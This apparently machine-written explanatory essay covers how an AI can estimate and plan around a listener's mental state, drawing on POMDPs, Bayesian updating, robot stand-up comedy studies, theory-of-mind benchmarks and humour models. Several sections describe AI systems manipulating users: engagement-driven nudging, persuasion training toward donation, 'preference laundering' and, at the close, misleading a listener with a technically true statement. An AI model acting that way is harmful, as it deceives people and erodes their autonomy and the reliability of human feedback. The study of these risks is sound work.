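# How an AI Can Predict and Plan Around Changes in a Listener's Mind

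## The cycle of speaking, observing and speaking again

An AI can choose what to say based on how it expects its words to affect the listener's mind. Before telling a joke, for example, it has to guess the listener's mood, because a pun that amuses a relaxed listener may annoy a tired one. It also has to predict how the joke would change that mood. After telling the joke, it observes whether the listener laughs, groans or stays silent. It then has to choose its next remark for a listener who has changed a little, because they now know the joke and may like the AI more or less for telling it.

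The listener's *mental state* is what they believe, want, intend and feel at a given moment. The machine never observes it directly, so it works from a *state estimate*, a set of probabilities over the states the listener may be in, such as 60% bored, 30% cheerful and 10% upset. A *transition model* predicts the listener's next mental state from the present one and a candidate remark. To make its *choice*, the machine compares candidate remarks by how well their predicted results serve its goal. The *observation* is whatever the machine can detect of the listener's reaction, and in the *update* the machine revises its state estimate to fit that observation. One round of these steps is an *interaction cycle*, and the next round starts from the revised estimate.

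These parts can fail separately. An AI may read the listener's mood correctly but wrongly predict how they will react to a joke, or it may get both right while pursuing a goal the listener would object to.

### A decision problem with a hidden state

Researchers already had a mathematical model for problems of this shape, the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, introduce it with a robot that has to find its way around a large office building. The robot has a map, but it sometimes overshoots when it turns and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner, so it is never certain where it is. With a listener's mind in place of the building, the components are:

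state s, remark a, reaction o, transition p(s′ | s, a), observation p(o | s, a), reward r(s, a)

The vertical bar reads "given", so the transition model p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the listener ends up in state s′ if they were in state s and the machine made remark a. The observation term p(o | s, a) is the probability that a listener in state s has reaction o to remark a, such as a bored listener laughing at a pun. Kaelbling and colleagues tie the observation to the state after the action, but they note that a version using the state before it is equivalent. The earlier state suits jokes because a laugh depends on the listener's mood when the joke is told. The reward is the number the system is trained or programmed to maximise. Somebody has to choose it, and the mathematics allows any choice, including laughs per minute, the listener's wellbeing or the listener's spending.

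"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the latest action. For a conversation, this makes s enormous, because s must include everything from the past that affects how the listener will react. A listener who heard a joke yesterday will react differently to it today, so s must record that they heard it.

A toy example from the same paper shows how an estimate of a hidden state can become more certain. A robot is in a corridor of four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. The robot is equally likely to start in any of those three. It tries to move east twice, and each attempt has a nine in ten chance of working and otherwise sends it west. It doesn't see the goal after either attempt. From its two moves and the absence of a goal, it can raise the probability that it is in the easternmost square from 0.33 to about 0.74. A speaker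 can likewise learn something about a listener's mind when a joke is met with silence.

A POMDP also has no separate class of actions for gathering information. The robot uses up time when it stops to ask the way, and it learns something when it drives into a dead end. Remarks work the same way. A joke both changes the listener's mood and reveals it, and even asking "how are you feeling?" can make a person feel looked after or pestered. A machine that can only talk therefore can't measure its listener without changing them in some way.

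Unlike the robot, the joke-telling machine has nothing equivalent to a map. Kaelbling and colleagues assume a complete and correct model of how the world responds to actions, and their method needs a list of all possible states. Nobody has either for a person. The POMDP is therefore best read as a statement of the joke-telling machine's problem, which any real system solves only roughly.

Designers of dialogue systems adopted hidden-state models to handle uncertainty. According to the survey *Conversational Agents* (2022), the first decision models of dialogue treated the state as observable, and they could not cope with speech recognition errors or uncertainty about what the user wanted or had just said. Hidden-state models replaced the single assumed state with probabilities over possible states. These states included only the user's goal, their last move and the history of the dialogue.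 A full mental state also includes what the person believes and feels, and the system's own remarks keep changing it.

### Planning a remark for its effect

Researchers have treated talk as planned action on another mind since the late 1970s. A speech act is something a person does by speaking, such as requesting or informing. *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts* (Cohen and Perrault, 1979) describes speech acts in the format that planning programs of the time used for physical actions. Each act has conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that hold afterwards. A speech act mainly changes what the speaker and hearer believe about each other.

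Cohen and Perrault define those effects narrowly. If a speaker informs a hearer that the train leaves from gate 8, the effect is only that the hearer believes the speaker believes it. For the hearer to believe it herself takes a further step, CONVINCE. They concede that their version of this step makes convincing too easy, since the hearer adopts a belief as soon as she thinks the speaker holds it. One odd consequence, described in a footnote, is that a speaker who lies and then sees the hearer accept the lie can come to believe it himself because she does. In another footnote, they admit that the theory skips the stage at which people check whether an action worked before updating their beliefs, so it leaves out the observing half of the cycle.

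Field and Ramsay (2006), in *How to change a person's mind*, illustrate the difficulty by comparing a robot with a man. Rob the robot can plan how to make tea without considering what the cups think about where they should go, because cups have no opinions. John wants Sally to believe that he is kind, but he cannot put that belief directly into her mind. He can give her chocolate, compliment her, lend her his credit card or tell her that he is kind, but Sally might infer several different things from any of these. So John has to work back from the belief he wants her to have to an act from which she will probably infer it, given what she already believes.

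Field and Ramsay wrote a program that plans remarks this way, including a joke. John and Sally have been bird-watching for hours and have seen only pigeons, and John thinks Sally is fed up. When another pigeon lands, he says, "There's an albatross!" For the joke to work, Sally must notice that he has said something they both know is false, infer that he means something else, infer that he means to be funny, and cheer up. The program represents these steps as rules about what John thinks Sally believes, so it can also work out when the joke would fail.

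In a companion example, John tries to impress Sally by confidently calling an unfamiliar bird a dodo. Sally knows that it is a buzzard. She still thinks he means well, but she now considers him an unreliable source, so she is less likely to believe what he tells her afterwards.

Later work restored the observation step. *Cognitive Planning for Persuasive Multimodal Interaction* (Lorini, Ochs and Sabouret, 2024) describes a conversational agent that tries to motivate people to exercise. The agent combines a planner with a module that revises the agent's beliefs after each reply. The paper also notes that the planned act need not be speech. In its example, Ann leaves her office door ajar so that Bob will see it, infer that she is busy and decide not to knock.

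*Theory of mind* is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and feelings to others. Psychologists have mostly tested it by asking people to predict what someone will do. *Planning with Theory of Mind* (Ho, Saxe and Cushman, 2022) argues that people also use it to plan how to change what others think, feel and do, and that planning demands more of it than prediction does. For example, Harold wants lunch from a Lebanese food truck that he saw in the north lot, but it has since moved to the south lot. His friend Grace doesn't need theory of mind to predict that he will walk north. She only needs to have noticed that he goes wherever he last saw the truck.

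Getting Harold to the south lot is harder. Suppose he uses the south door only when the truck is in the south lot. His use of the door predicts where he will eat, but urging him through it wouldn't help, because he would step outside and turn north. Grace has to change his belief about where the truck is, for instance by telling him to look out of a south window. She needs a *causal model* to work this out, one that predicts what follows from changing something as well as from seeing it. *Planning theory of mind* means using such a model to choose actions that change another mind, and a language model that predicts behaviour well may still be poor at it.

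A transition model learned from recorded conversations can reflect correlation rather than causation. If people mostly joke with friends who are already in good spirits, the recordings will show good moods after jokes whether or not the jokes affected anyone's mood.

### Three ways for a system to change its listener

The machine described so far uses a model of its listener, but a machine can influence people without one. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) distinguish incentive from intent. A system has an *incentive* to change people if doing so raises its reward in training. It has *intent*, in their sense, if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective, and they add that this is not a claim about its moral status. A system can also affect people incidentally. These distinctions suggest three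 cases.

One approach is explicit modelling, in which the system represents the listener's mental state and chooses remarks by their predicted effect on it. *Affect Control Processes* (Hoey, Schröder and Alhothali, 2013) presents BayesAct, a POMDP of this kind. BayesAct keeps probabilities over how good, powerful and active the people in an interaction seem to one another, and it weighs its effect on those feelings against progress on the task. Hoey and colleagues applied it to an exam tutor and to a device that helps a person with Alzheimer's disease wash their hands.

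*Stop Training Against Soft Users* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes language models trained to persuade, negotiate and give emotional support. The system estimates the user's state from the dialogue so far. It writes short texts describing the user's beliefs, desires and intentions, and gives numbers for receptivity, confidence and how positive the user feels. It earns reward as the user moves from their own starting point towards a target state, which in a charity task is a receptive user who intends to donate, and loses reward for errors in its estimate. During training, the user is another language model, and a third model produces the "true" state used to check the estimate. Accuracy is therefore measured as agreement between two models, which doesn't establish that either is right about what a real donor thinks.

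*Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues at Meta, 2025) proposes a research programme in which avatars, smart glasses and robots would keep an explicit "mental world model" of the user's beliefs, goals, intentions and emotions. They would use it to predict how the user will feel about a message and adjust their approach.

In learned influence, by contrast, nobody builds in a model of the listener. Training reinforces whatever behaviour brings rewarded reactions, such as approval, clicks or watch time. Ho and colleagues describe the human counterpart as habit. If Harold smiles whenever Grace uses a certain turn of phrase, and she enjoys the smile, she may use the phrase more often without ever thinking about his mind. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender system trained for engagement, which could do well by nudging people into a long video series that they then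 feel too invested in to abandon. When such a system maximises its total reward over many steps, it has an incentive to change the user now so that later rewards come more easily. It may never act on that incentive, for example because it had too little data or training to learn how.

In the remaining case, the system changes the listener as a side effect, without being rewarded for the change. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw a biased algorithm's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it on about 33% of the trials where the algorithm disagreed with them and on 0.3% of those where it agreed. The algorithm was designed to classify faces and was not rewarded for persuading anyone, but working with it still increased the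 participants' own bias.

Autocomplete can change users' opinions this way. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026), a post on the blog beSpacific, reproduces the abstract of two experiments with 2,582 participants. Their stated attitudes moved towards the slant of the suggestions they saw while writing. The researchers had added that slant on purpose, so the shift was a side effect of how the program worked but not an accident on their part.

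It can be hard to tell from outside whether a person who successfully influences another used theory of mind or a habit, and Ho and colleagues list how to establish this as an open question. The problem is harder with language models, because they might develop a model of the listener that their designers never built in. Carroll and colleagues point to evidence that language models trained only on transcripts of board-game moves can learn to represent the state of the board.

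### Why the cycle matters for AI alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people want, and much of it relies on human feedback. Raters compare answers, users approve or complain, and developers train the next version on the results. This works best if the judges don't change while the system improves, but in a conversation the AI changes the person judging it. If the joke-telling machine's ratings rise over a month, we can't tell from the ratings alone whether its jokes have improved or the listener has come to like the kind of jokes it tells.

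Forbidding all change would not help. Carroll and colleagues note that people change without any manipulation, and that many changes are good, such as learning something from the news. The harder cases are changes that suit the system. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives become part of the user's preferences through long interaction. The user then asks for what the system was already aiming at, and approves when the system provides it.

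## Inferring the listener's state from a reaction

A laugh doesn't reveal what mood the listener is in, but it makes some moods more likely than others. How far the AI should revise its state estimate depends on how likely each mood seemed before the joke, and on how often a listener in each mood would laugh at it. *Bayes' rule* combines the two:

p(s | o, a) = p(o | s, a) × p(s) ÷ p(o | a)

Here p(s) is the probability the AI assigned to state s before it told joke a, and p(o | s, a) is the POMDP's observation term. The divisor p(o | a) is the probability of reaction o, summed over every state the listener may be in.

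In an invented example, an AI thinks its listener is "at ease" with probability 0.6 and otherwise "guarded". It has a teasing joke that gets a laugh with probability 0.8 from a listener at ease and 0.1 from a guarded one. The probability that the listener is at ease and laughs is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the probability that they are guarded and laugh is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, so the probability of a laugh is 0.52. If the listener laughs, the probability that they are at ease rises to 0.48/0.52, or about 0.92. If they stay silent, the same calculation gives 0.12/0.48, so the probability falls to 0.25.

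Both results describe the mood in which the listener heard the joke. If the joke itself relaxed or annoyed them, the AI needs its transition model to work out their current mood. Weighted by how likely each reaction was, the two results average 0.6, the AI's starting estimate. The AI can expect to learn something from the reaction, but not that the listener is more at ease than it thought, because if it expected that, it should have raised its estimate before telling the joke.

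The arithmetic is easy, but the 0.8 and the 0.1 are hard to measure, because that requires knowing how at ease many listeners really were when they heard the joke. The people who built the first joke-telling machines mostly used cruder rules, such as treating a loud noise as a good sign.

### Robots on the comedy stage

Robot comedians are the simplest version of the cycle that has been built. *The Theater Stage as Laboratory* (Mirowski, Branch and Mathewson, 2025) traces them to 2010, when the roboticist Heather Knight put a Nao, a small humanoid robot, on stage with jokes that people had written. Davis, in a profile for Carnegie Mellon University, describes a performance in which audience members held up green cards to show that they liked a joke. Red cards would have steered the robot away from similar jokes. The robot also measured the noise of laughter and applause. *How to Shape the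 Humor of a Robot* (Weber, Ritschel and colleagues, 2018) reports that the robot combined this feedback with attributes attached to each joke and picked the next joke to maximise the audience's enjoyment.

Knight's robot had to infer less because people used the cards to report their opinion directly. But Weber and colleagues point out that in ordinary conversation, stopping to ask whether a joke was funny can spoil the flow.

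In *Robot Stand-up*, Katevas, Healey and Harris programmed a life-size robot, RoboThespian, to treat any sound above a set loudness for more than a second as laughter or applause. After a punchline, the robot waited 1.5 seconds for such a sound. If none came, it went on to the next line. Otherwise, it waited up to four seconds for the laughter to finish.

In *What's the Deal With Robot Comedy?*, Naomi Fitter, a roboticist who also does stand-up, describes teaching a Nao robot called Jon to perform. At Jon's first two shows, audiences sometimes laughed so long at one joke that they couldn't hear the set-up of the next. Fitter therefore had the robot count sounds in slices of about 0.2 seconds and carry on once a running average fell below a threshold. The robot also used the loudest second of the response to estimate roughly whether the joke had worked. Its estimate matched a human rater's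 label about 60% of the time, and the rater judged another 15% of the estimates different but acceptable.

Jon used the estimate to choose a follow-up line. In one joke, Jon said it did many auditions but got few bookings because people found it too robotic. If the audience laughed, it asked them to tell the booking agents how funny the joke was. If they didn't, it apologised for getting caught in a loop and then got caught in one.

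*Comedians in Cafes Getting Data* (Vilk and Fitter, 2020) tested the timing and the follow-up lines separately. The timing study covered 22 performances in the Los Angeles area. In one version, Jon waited five seconds after every joke, whatever the audience did. In the other, it paused for laughter and continued as the laughter died down. The researchers scored recordings of the audience afterwards, and KOIN reported that the score depended on whether people laughed together, laughed here and there, or stayed mostly silent. Jon was significantly funnier with the adaptive timing.

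The later study covered ten performances in Oregon, all with good timing. The follow-up lines improved the response to individual jokes about 80% of the time, but they didn't necessarily make the whole act funnier. According to Oregon State University, the audiences had only 10 to 20 people, and Fitter thought the size of the crowd, the setting and the novelty of a robot comedian may all have affected how they responded.

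By Fitter's account, when the robot misjudged a joke's success, its follow-up line came across as sarcasm, and the audience loved it. A good reaction to the follow-up therefore didn't confirm that the robot had read the reaction to the joke correctly.

Faces give more detail than audience noise. In *Robot Comedy Lab* (Katevas, Healey and Harris, 2015), the robot RoboThespian performed on two nights at the Barbican Centre in London while software scored how happy each face looked, from 0 to 100. The study captured data from 41 people, and the average score was 44.2 in the two seconds before a punchline, 44.8 during it and 47.1 in the two seconds after. The rise is small, but it follows the punchline, so people were responding to the jokes and not only to the novelty of a robot telling them.

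The robot also looked at audience members it picked at random. Their scores averaged 45.1 both before and during the look, then dropped to 42.1 just after it. Of the three gestures the researchers analysed, only pointing and saying "you go first" had a reliable effect, raising the average from 42.3 to 52.2.

Katevas and colleagues regard a smile as something a person displays to somebody, in this case the robot. They had predicted that people would look happier when they thought the robot was attending to them, however funny they found the material. On that view, the drop after each look is a response to losing the robot's attention. If so, a machine that interpreted the drop as boredom with the joke would be wrong, even if it had measured the drop accurately.

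Weber and colleagues built a robot that learned which kinds of joke, grimace and sound made a particular person laugh and smile. Each of 24 students had two sessions, one with the learning robot and one with a version that chose at random. The two versions did about equally well across all the sessions, but in the first session alone, with 12 students per version, the learning robot got significantly more laughter and smiling. Students who started with the learning robot mostly stayed amused by the random one in the second session, while those who started with the random one mostly didn't warm to its replacement. Weber and colleagues attributed this to first impressions, which means that a laugh in the second session was partly evidence about the first.

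Knight's robot estimated which jokes an audience enjoyed, and Jon estimated whether the last joke had worked. Weber's robot represented the listener's state as two numbers, the probability of a smile and the probability of a laugh at that moment. None of these robots represented what a listener believed or wanted, and none could distinguish a listener who got the joke from one who was laughing along. Jon's software also made no allowance for audiences that laugh more readily than others, though Fitter suggested correcting for this by measuring each audience's usual response.

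### Reading a listener from text

In a text conversation, the evidence is the listener's next message. It can be far more informative than a laugh, since a person may write that they are tired or have heard the joke before. It is also harder to use with Bayes' rule, because nobody can list every possible message with its probability in each state. Some recent designs still use a Bayesian structure, such as *Know You Before You Speak* (2026), which pairs a transition model with an observation model for what the user writes. A language model can also name a state directly from the conversation, without estimating these probabilities first.

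*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models on three kinds of conversation between people: counselling sessions, emotional support chats and persuasion attempts. In the identification task, the model reads a roughly 150-to-200-word extract and picks the right description of a speaker's state from four options. Separate questions cover belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge and trust. In the forecasting task, the model gets the correct descriptions of all six but none of the dialogue, and picks which of four continuations fits them. Guessing would score 25% on either task. The ranges below cover the three kinds of conversation.

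| Model | Identifying the state | Forecasting the dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98–99% | 80–87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92–97% | 20–38% |
| GPT-5 | 93–95% | 15–17% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97–99% | 10–12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27–35% | 7–17% |

A model's skill at identifying a listener's state was only loosely related to its skill at forecasting. Models that ranked higher on one task tended to rank higher on the other (rank correlation 0.67), but the linear correlation was weak and not statistically significant. DeepSeek V3 was among the best at identifying states but forecast worse than chance.

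The models scored far below the 25% expected from guessing, so something about the wrong continuations must have led the models to choose them. GPT-4o had written these continuations to resemble the real one closely. When Yadav and colleagues replaced them with continuations from unrelated conversations, scores rose by 44 to 83 percentage points. So the models could match a state to a continuation when the topic revealed the answer, but mostly not when they had to rely on the state alone.

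The harder version is solvable. On a sample of 20 forecasting questions, a professional counsellor got all of them right, while Gemini 3 Pro and an expert on the research team each got 80%. The researchers also gave Gemini's written reasoning, with the answer letters masked, to a weaker model, Mistral 24B. Mistral's score on the counselling questions rose from 6% to 60%, which the researchers take as evidence that the skill can be passed on. But the reasoning still included Gemini's grounds for ruling out options, so Mistral may also have been given much of the answer.

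The forecasting task is harder than a real conversation because it withholds the dialogue, which an AI would normally have. Yadav and colleagues left the dialogue out because a model that has it can pick the continuation that stays on topic without accounting for the speaker's state. Scores rose steadily as they restored it. The results are also dated because Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026, and Yadav and colleagues expect that the gap may shift with newer models.

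The high identification scores raise a larger concern because nobody asked the speakers what they had been thinking. GPT-4o produced the "correct" states and human verifiers checked them. A score of 95% therefore means that a model usually agrees with readings that GPT-4o proposed and the verifiers accepted. Crowd workers scored only 24% to 32% on the same task, which is close to guessing. Yadav and colleagues attribute this to the strain of concentrating on long, specialised dialogues. That may be right, but the test still lacks a good measure of how well ordinary people do.

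Multiple-choice answers also don't show how confident a model is. A model that picks "the client trusts the counsellor" might put the probability at 55% or at 95%, and Bayes' rule would give very different results after the next message. Several strong models also scored lower on trust. GPT-4.1 scored 78% on trust and at least 96% on each of the other five attributes. If John didn't notice that his remark about the dodo had made Sally trust him somewhat less, he would overestimate how readily she would believe the next thing he told her.

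### What a model represents about its user

A language model may hold information about a user that never appears in its replies. Researchers look for it with a *probe*, a simple program they train to predict something about the user from the numbers the model computes internally as it processes the conversation. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) describes probes for 13 user attributes in three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. The probes lost little accuracy when the internal numbers were compressed into a single "user vector".

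A successful probe doesn't establish that the model has worked anything out about the user. If somebody mentions their grandchildren, the text already gives away a good deal about their age, and the probe may only be picking up the word. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe with two other scores. The *floor* is what simple features of the input already predict, and the *ceiling* is the best that anything could do with the full input. The useful figure is the share of the gap between them that the probe recovers:

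share recovered = (probe − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

Suppose, for illustration, that the floor is 0.55 and the ceiling is 0.75. A probe score of 0.60 then recovers only a quarter of the gap. Garg applied this kind of check to four influential probing studies, including one on whether models represent their users' demographics. Some of the studies' claims held up against a floor computed from the input text alone, but the text itself largely explained others. A high probe score alone therefore can't establish that a model internally represents its user.

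Steering can test whether the model uses the information. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* does this by pushing the user vector from the average for one class of user towards the average for another, and comparing the effect with that of a random push. If the model's replies change to suit the new class, the vector helps shape what the model says.

Even a convincing result about age would not solve the joke-telling machine's problem, because a person's age stays the same during a conversation. The machine has to detect whether the listener has become more guarded since the last joke.

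### Reactions with more than one cause

A laugh is weaker evidence that a listener is at ease if guarded listeners also laugh to be polite. In the invented example, suppose politeness makes guarded listeners laugh with probability 0.5 instead of 0.1. A laugh then raises the probability of "at ease" from 0.6 to only about 0.71. An AI that still assumed 0.1 would calculate 0.92 and might keep teasing someone who wanted it to stop.

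More jokes won't necessarily correct the mistake, because someone who laughs politely once will probably do it again. With the original numbers, and a listener whose mood stays the same, a second laugh raises the estimate to about 0.99. That calculation treats the two laughs as independent evidence, so if both were polite, the AI would become more confident in its error.

Sensors add further errors. Weber and colleagues report that their laugh and smile recognition was about 80% reliable. If the AI in the example had a detector that was right 80% of the time, a detected laugh would raise the probability of "at ease" to about 0.80. Late reactions can also mislead the AI. Some of the students in their study needed a moment to understand a joke and laughed only after the robot had moved on, so the robot underrated those jokes.

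Silence is harder to interpret because it has many possible causes. The listener may be bored, offended, confused or distracted, or may not have heard. When Jon's audience was still laughing at one joke during the set-up for the next, any silence after the second punchline was partly due to the first joke's success. Suppose the listener in the example has an even chance of missing the joke. Silence then lowers the probability of "at ease" from 0.6 to about 0.49, compared with 0.25 in the original calculation.

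Sensing more kinds of reaction can separate some of these causes. In *Read the Room, Robot!*, Gray, Myers and Fitter proposed reading faces as well as sound, so that a robot could tell a merely unamused audience from a confused or sceptical one. If the whole room grimaced at a risky joke, the robot might ask whether the joke had come too soon. Their early system could detect the relevant facial movements, but they had not yet trained models to interpret them.

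A camera helps less when a listener wants to hide their state. *LifeSide* (2026), a benchmark for AI companions, includes this behavior in its user simulator, the program that plays the listener. The simulator first generates a hidden thought and then turns it into visible speech. Its instructions allow it to hesitate, mask the thought, reveal only part of it, or change the subject to something practical. Testers can then compare the companion's guess with the hidden thought, which they can never do with a person. But they can't learn from the simulator whether real people hide things in the same way.

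A performer can also change how people react without changing how much they enjoy the act. Katevas and colleagues cite research on street performers, who work hard to elicit responses from their audiences and sometimes train them to respond. These efforts often take up more than 90% of the performance. By the end, loud applause partly reflects the training. An AI that praised its listener for laughing could produce the same effect, and its old estimates of how often a guarded person laughs would no longer be accurate.

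Finally, even a sincere reaction may not show what the AI needs to know. People can laugh at a joke they consider unacceptable, and *Humor Style Drives Laughter, Topic Shapes Acceptability* (2026), a study of a robot telling jokes in two languages, separates laughter from acceptability in its title. Reactions are even less informative when the AI is trying to teach or advise. A student who writes "got it, thanks" has expressed approval, which is weak evidence of understanding and weaker evidence that the lesson will help in next week's exam. The AI would have to set the student a new problem to check understanding, and hear how the exam went to judge whether the lesson helped.

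## Predicting how a joke or statement will change the listener

A machine can learn from a listener's laugh only after it has told the joke. To choose between jokes beforehand, it needs a transition model that predicts how each one would change the listener. According to a long-standing theory of humour, the setup leads the listener to one interpretation, and the punchline forces them to replace it with another. If the theory is right, the model has to predict both what the setup will lead the listener to believe and how the punchline will overturn that belief.

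### A belief and its collapse

*The Funny Thing About Incongruity* (Kao, Levy and Goodman, 2013) tested a model of humour on puns such as "It was an emotional wedding. Even the cake was in tiers." The first sentence makes the listener think of crying guests. The next few words keep them thinking about crying, and the last one sounds like "tears". But cakes don't cry, so this interpretation fails as soon as it is complete. The listener can still make sense of the sentence by remembering that wedding cakes come in tiers.

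To predict the laugh, an AI has to predict each of these steps for the person it is talking to. The listener has to know that wedding cakes have tiers. They have to follow closely enough to expect crying and then notice that this can't be right. They also can't already know the joke, because someone who knows the ending never forms the false expectation. A small child who has only seen flat cakes may imagine a crying cake, and may well laugh at that instead.

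Getting a joke is different from enjoying it. *What's in a pun?*, an article on how the sound of a pun relates to its funniness, adopts a distinction between joke competence, the ability to tell that something is a joke, and humour competence, the ability to appreciate it. An AI could correctly predict that its listener will understand the cake joke and still be wrong about whether they will laugh.

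Kao and colleagues measured the clash of interpretations in two ways. *Ambiguity* is high when both meanings are about equally likely given the words in the sentence. *Distinctiveness* is high when different words support each meaning, as when "emotional" supports "tears" and "cake" supports "tiers".

ambiguity = −Σ p(m | w) ln p(m | w)

distinctiveness = D(F₁ ‖ F₂) + D(F₂ ‖ F₁)

Here m is one of the two meanings and w stands for the words of the sentence. F₁ gives the probability that each word is relevant if the first meaning is right, and F₂ does the same for the second meaning. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

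To calculate these measures, the researchers had 200 people rate how closely pairs of words were related. Another 100 people rated the funniness of 235 sentences: 65 puns, 40 versions of puns with one word replaced, and 130 ordinary sentences. The table gives their figures for the wedding joke and three comparison sentences. The sentences in the first two rows both follow "It was an emotional wedding". A funniness of 0 is about average.

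| Sentence | Ambiguity | Distinctiveness | Funniness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even the cake was in tiers. | 0.333 | 3.424 | 1.541 |
| Even the mother-in-law was in tiers. | 0.693 | 2.916 | 0.057 |
| Boxes are stacked in tiers in the warehouse. | 0.018 | 3.203 | −0.560 |
| Tears ran down her cheeks as she watched a sad movie. | 0.00002 | 4.397 | −0.569 |

The mother-in-law sentence is split evenly between its two meanings, which is the highest ambiguity two meanings allow, but people found it no funnier than average. The sad movie has the highest distinctiveness and no ambiguity, and it isn't a joke. Neither measure is therefore enough alone to predict funniness, and even combining them puts the cake and the mother-in-law in the wrong order. The equation that Kao and colleagues fitted to all the ratings predicts a funniness of about 0.37 for the cake and 0.76 for the mother-in-law, but people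 found the cake funnier.

Across all 235 sentences, funniness had a correlation of 0.33 with ambiguity and 0.21 with distinctiveness. Together they accounted for 14.5% of the variation in the ratings. A longer 2016 version of the study used 435 sentences. According to the documentation of Linglib, a code library of linguistic models, ambiguity in that study separated puns from ordinary sentences but was unrelated to how funny people found one pun compared with another (r = 0.03). Distinctiveness did predict which puns were funnier. A joke-telling machine mostly has to choose between jokes, so ambiguity helps it little.

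The model also scores the whole sentence at once, so it leaves out the sequence in which the listener forms a belief and then abandons it. The timing of that change may matter. *A Complexity Science Account of Humor* reports that, in a comparison of 50 puns, people spent less time on the ones they rated funnier. That fits the idea that a quick resolution is funnier, although the recorded time also included deciding on a rating. The word ratings are also averages over many people, so the model gives the cake joke the same score for a pastry chef, a bored teenager and somebody who heard it yesterday.

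### Funny to whom?

Language models can predict laughter without an explicit theory of puns. *From Punchlines to Predictions* (Romanowski, Valois and Fukui, 2025) asked several models to pick out the funny lines in transcripts of 51 stand-up performances, averaging 106 seconds each. Their answers were scored against the lines the audience had laughed at, which a laughter detector identified from the recordings. The best model scored 51%, and people who did the same task scored 41%.

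Each line that drew a laugh earned credit according to how closely it resembled one of the lines picked, so these scores are not the share of laughs predicted. GPT-4o scored 48.9% when the researchers compared wording and 25.4% when they compared meaning, a bigger difference than the one between the best model and people. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may well do better. The tested models also had the complete transcript, including what the comedian said after the laugh, which a machine choosing its next joke doesn't have.

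Prompting a model to think about mental states may help it predict how a joke will affect a listener. In *Unveiling the Cognitive Compass*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 24 tests of emotional understanding, including one on recognising humour and one on explaining why people laughed. Strong commercial models did better when the prompt led them through the mental states involved, but this result is for the benchmark as a whole and may not hold for the humour tests. Explaining why people laughed is also easier than predicting whether they will.

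These tests treat a line as funny or not funny. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, instead treat humour as depending on the audience. Their system competed in a contest to write jokes that used given words or responded to a headline, and people voted between pairs of jokes. They argue that language models can now write plenty of plausible jokes and that the hard part is choosing the one a particular audience will like. Because people disagree so much about jokes, they treat a vote as a sample of the voter's taste rather than a measurement of the joke.

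Their system writes 50 candidates, throws out near-duplicates and jokes that break the contest's rules, and ranks the rest with a *preference model*. For each pair of jokes, a language model judges which has more of each of 17 features, such as dark humour, exaggeration and wordplay. A simple statistical model then learns from human votes which features tend to win. The preference model predicted the winner 83% of the time on votes from the humour section of Reddit, 77% on votes from the researchers' own website and 64% on votes from paid raters. When the researchers simply asked a language model which joke was better, it agreed with people only 32% to 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

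The preference model trained on Reddit did little better than guessing on the other two audiences. It predicted 52% of the paid raters' choices and 51% of the website visitors', where guessing would get 50%. Models trained on those two audiences transferred better, with accuracies between 61% and 72%. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from the jokes, which differ across the three collections. Still, a model's success in predicting what one audience finds funny is little evidence that it can do the same for another.

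The system came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish. Tikhonov and Ivanov had hoped to fit it to the contest's voters but couldn't get their votes in time, so they used the website's visitors instead. The ranking alone doesn't show how much the system gained from choosing well and how much from writing well.

Even a prediction based on the right audience averages over people, so it can be wrong about an individual. One listener may dislike puns that everyone else in the room enjoys, or may have heard them all before. Repetition is a particular problem for language models. Tikhonov and Ivanov cite a 2023 study by Jentzsch and Kersting in which more than 90% of 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT were repeats of the same 25.

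### What a listener concludes from a statement

Statements also change beliefs in ways that go beyond their literal content. In the *rational speech act* model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman proposed in 2012, the speaker chooses words by simulating what a listener would infer from them, and the listener interprets those words by asking why the speaker chose them.

Suppose a woman has given a speech at her sister's wedding and asks an AI whether the guests laughed. She thinks it equally likely that all of them did and that only some did. The AI can say "some of them laughed" or "all of them laughed". The model has three layers:

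literal listener: L₀(s | u) ∝ [u is true in s] × p(s)

speaker: S(u | s) ∝ L₀(s | u)^α

reasoning listener: L₁(s | u) ∝ S(u | s) × p(s)

Here, s is what happened and u is the utterance. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the probabilities in each line still need to be scaled to add up to one. α sets how strongly the speaker favours the most informative utterance. This example sets α to 1 and leaves out the full model's small penalty for longer utterances.

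"Some of them laughed" is literally true whether all the guests laughed or only some did, so a literal listener who hears it would stay at 50% for each. "All of them laughed" would make her 100% sure that everyone did. If everyone laughed, the speaker therefore gives "all" twice the weight of "some", and says "some" with probability 1/3. If only some guests laughed, "some" is the only true option, so the speaker says it with probability 1. The sister can follow this reasoning. When she hears "some", she gives a weight of 1 to the possibility that only some guests laughed and 1/3 to the possibility that everyone did, which makes the probability that only some laughed 0.75.

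An AI can use this calculation as a transition model for her beliefs. It can predict that "some of them laughed" will disappoint her, even though the words don't rule out that everyone laughed. It could also use this prediction to mislead her. If everyone laughed, it could say "some of them laughed", which would be true, and leave her 75% confident that some of them didn't.

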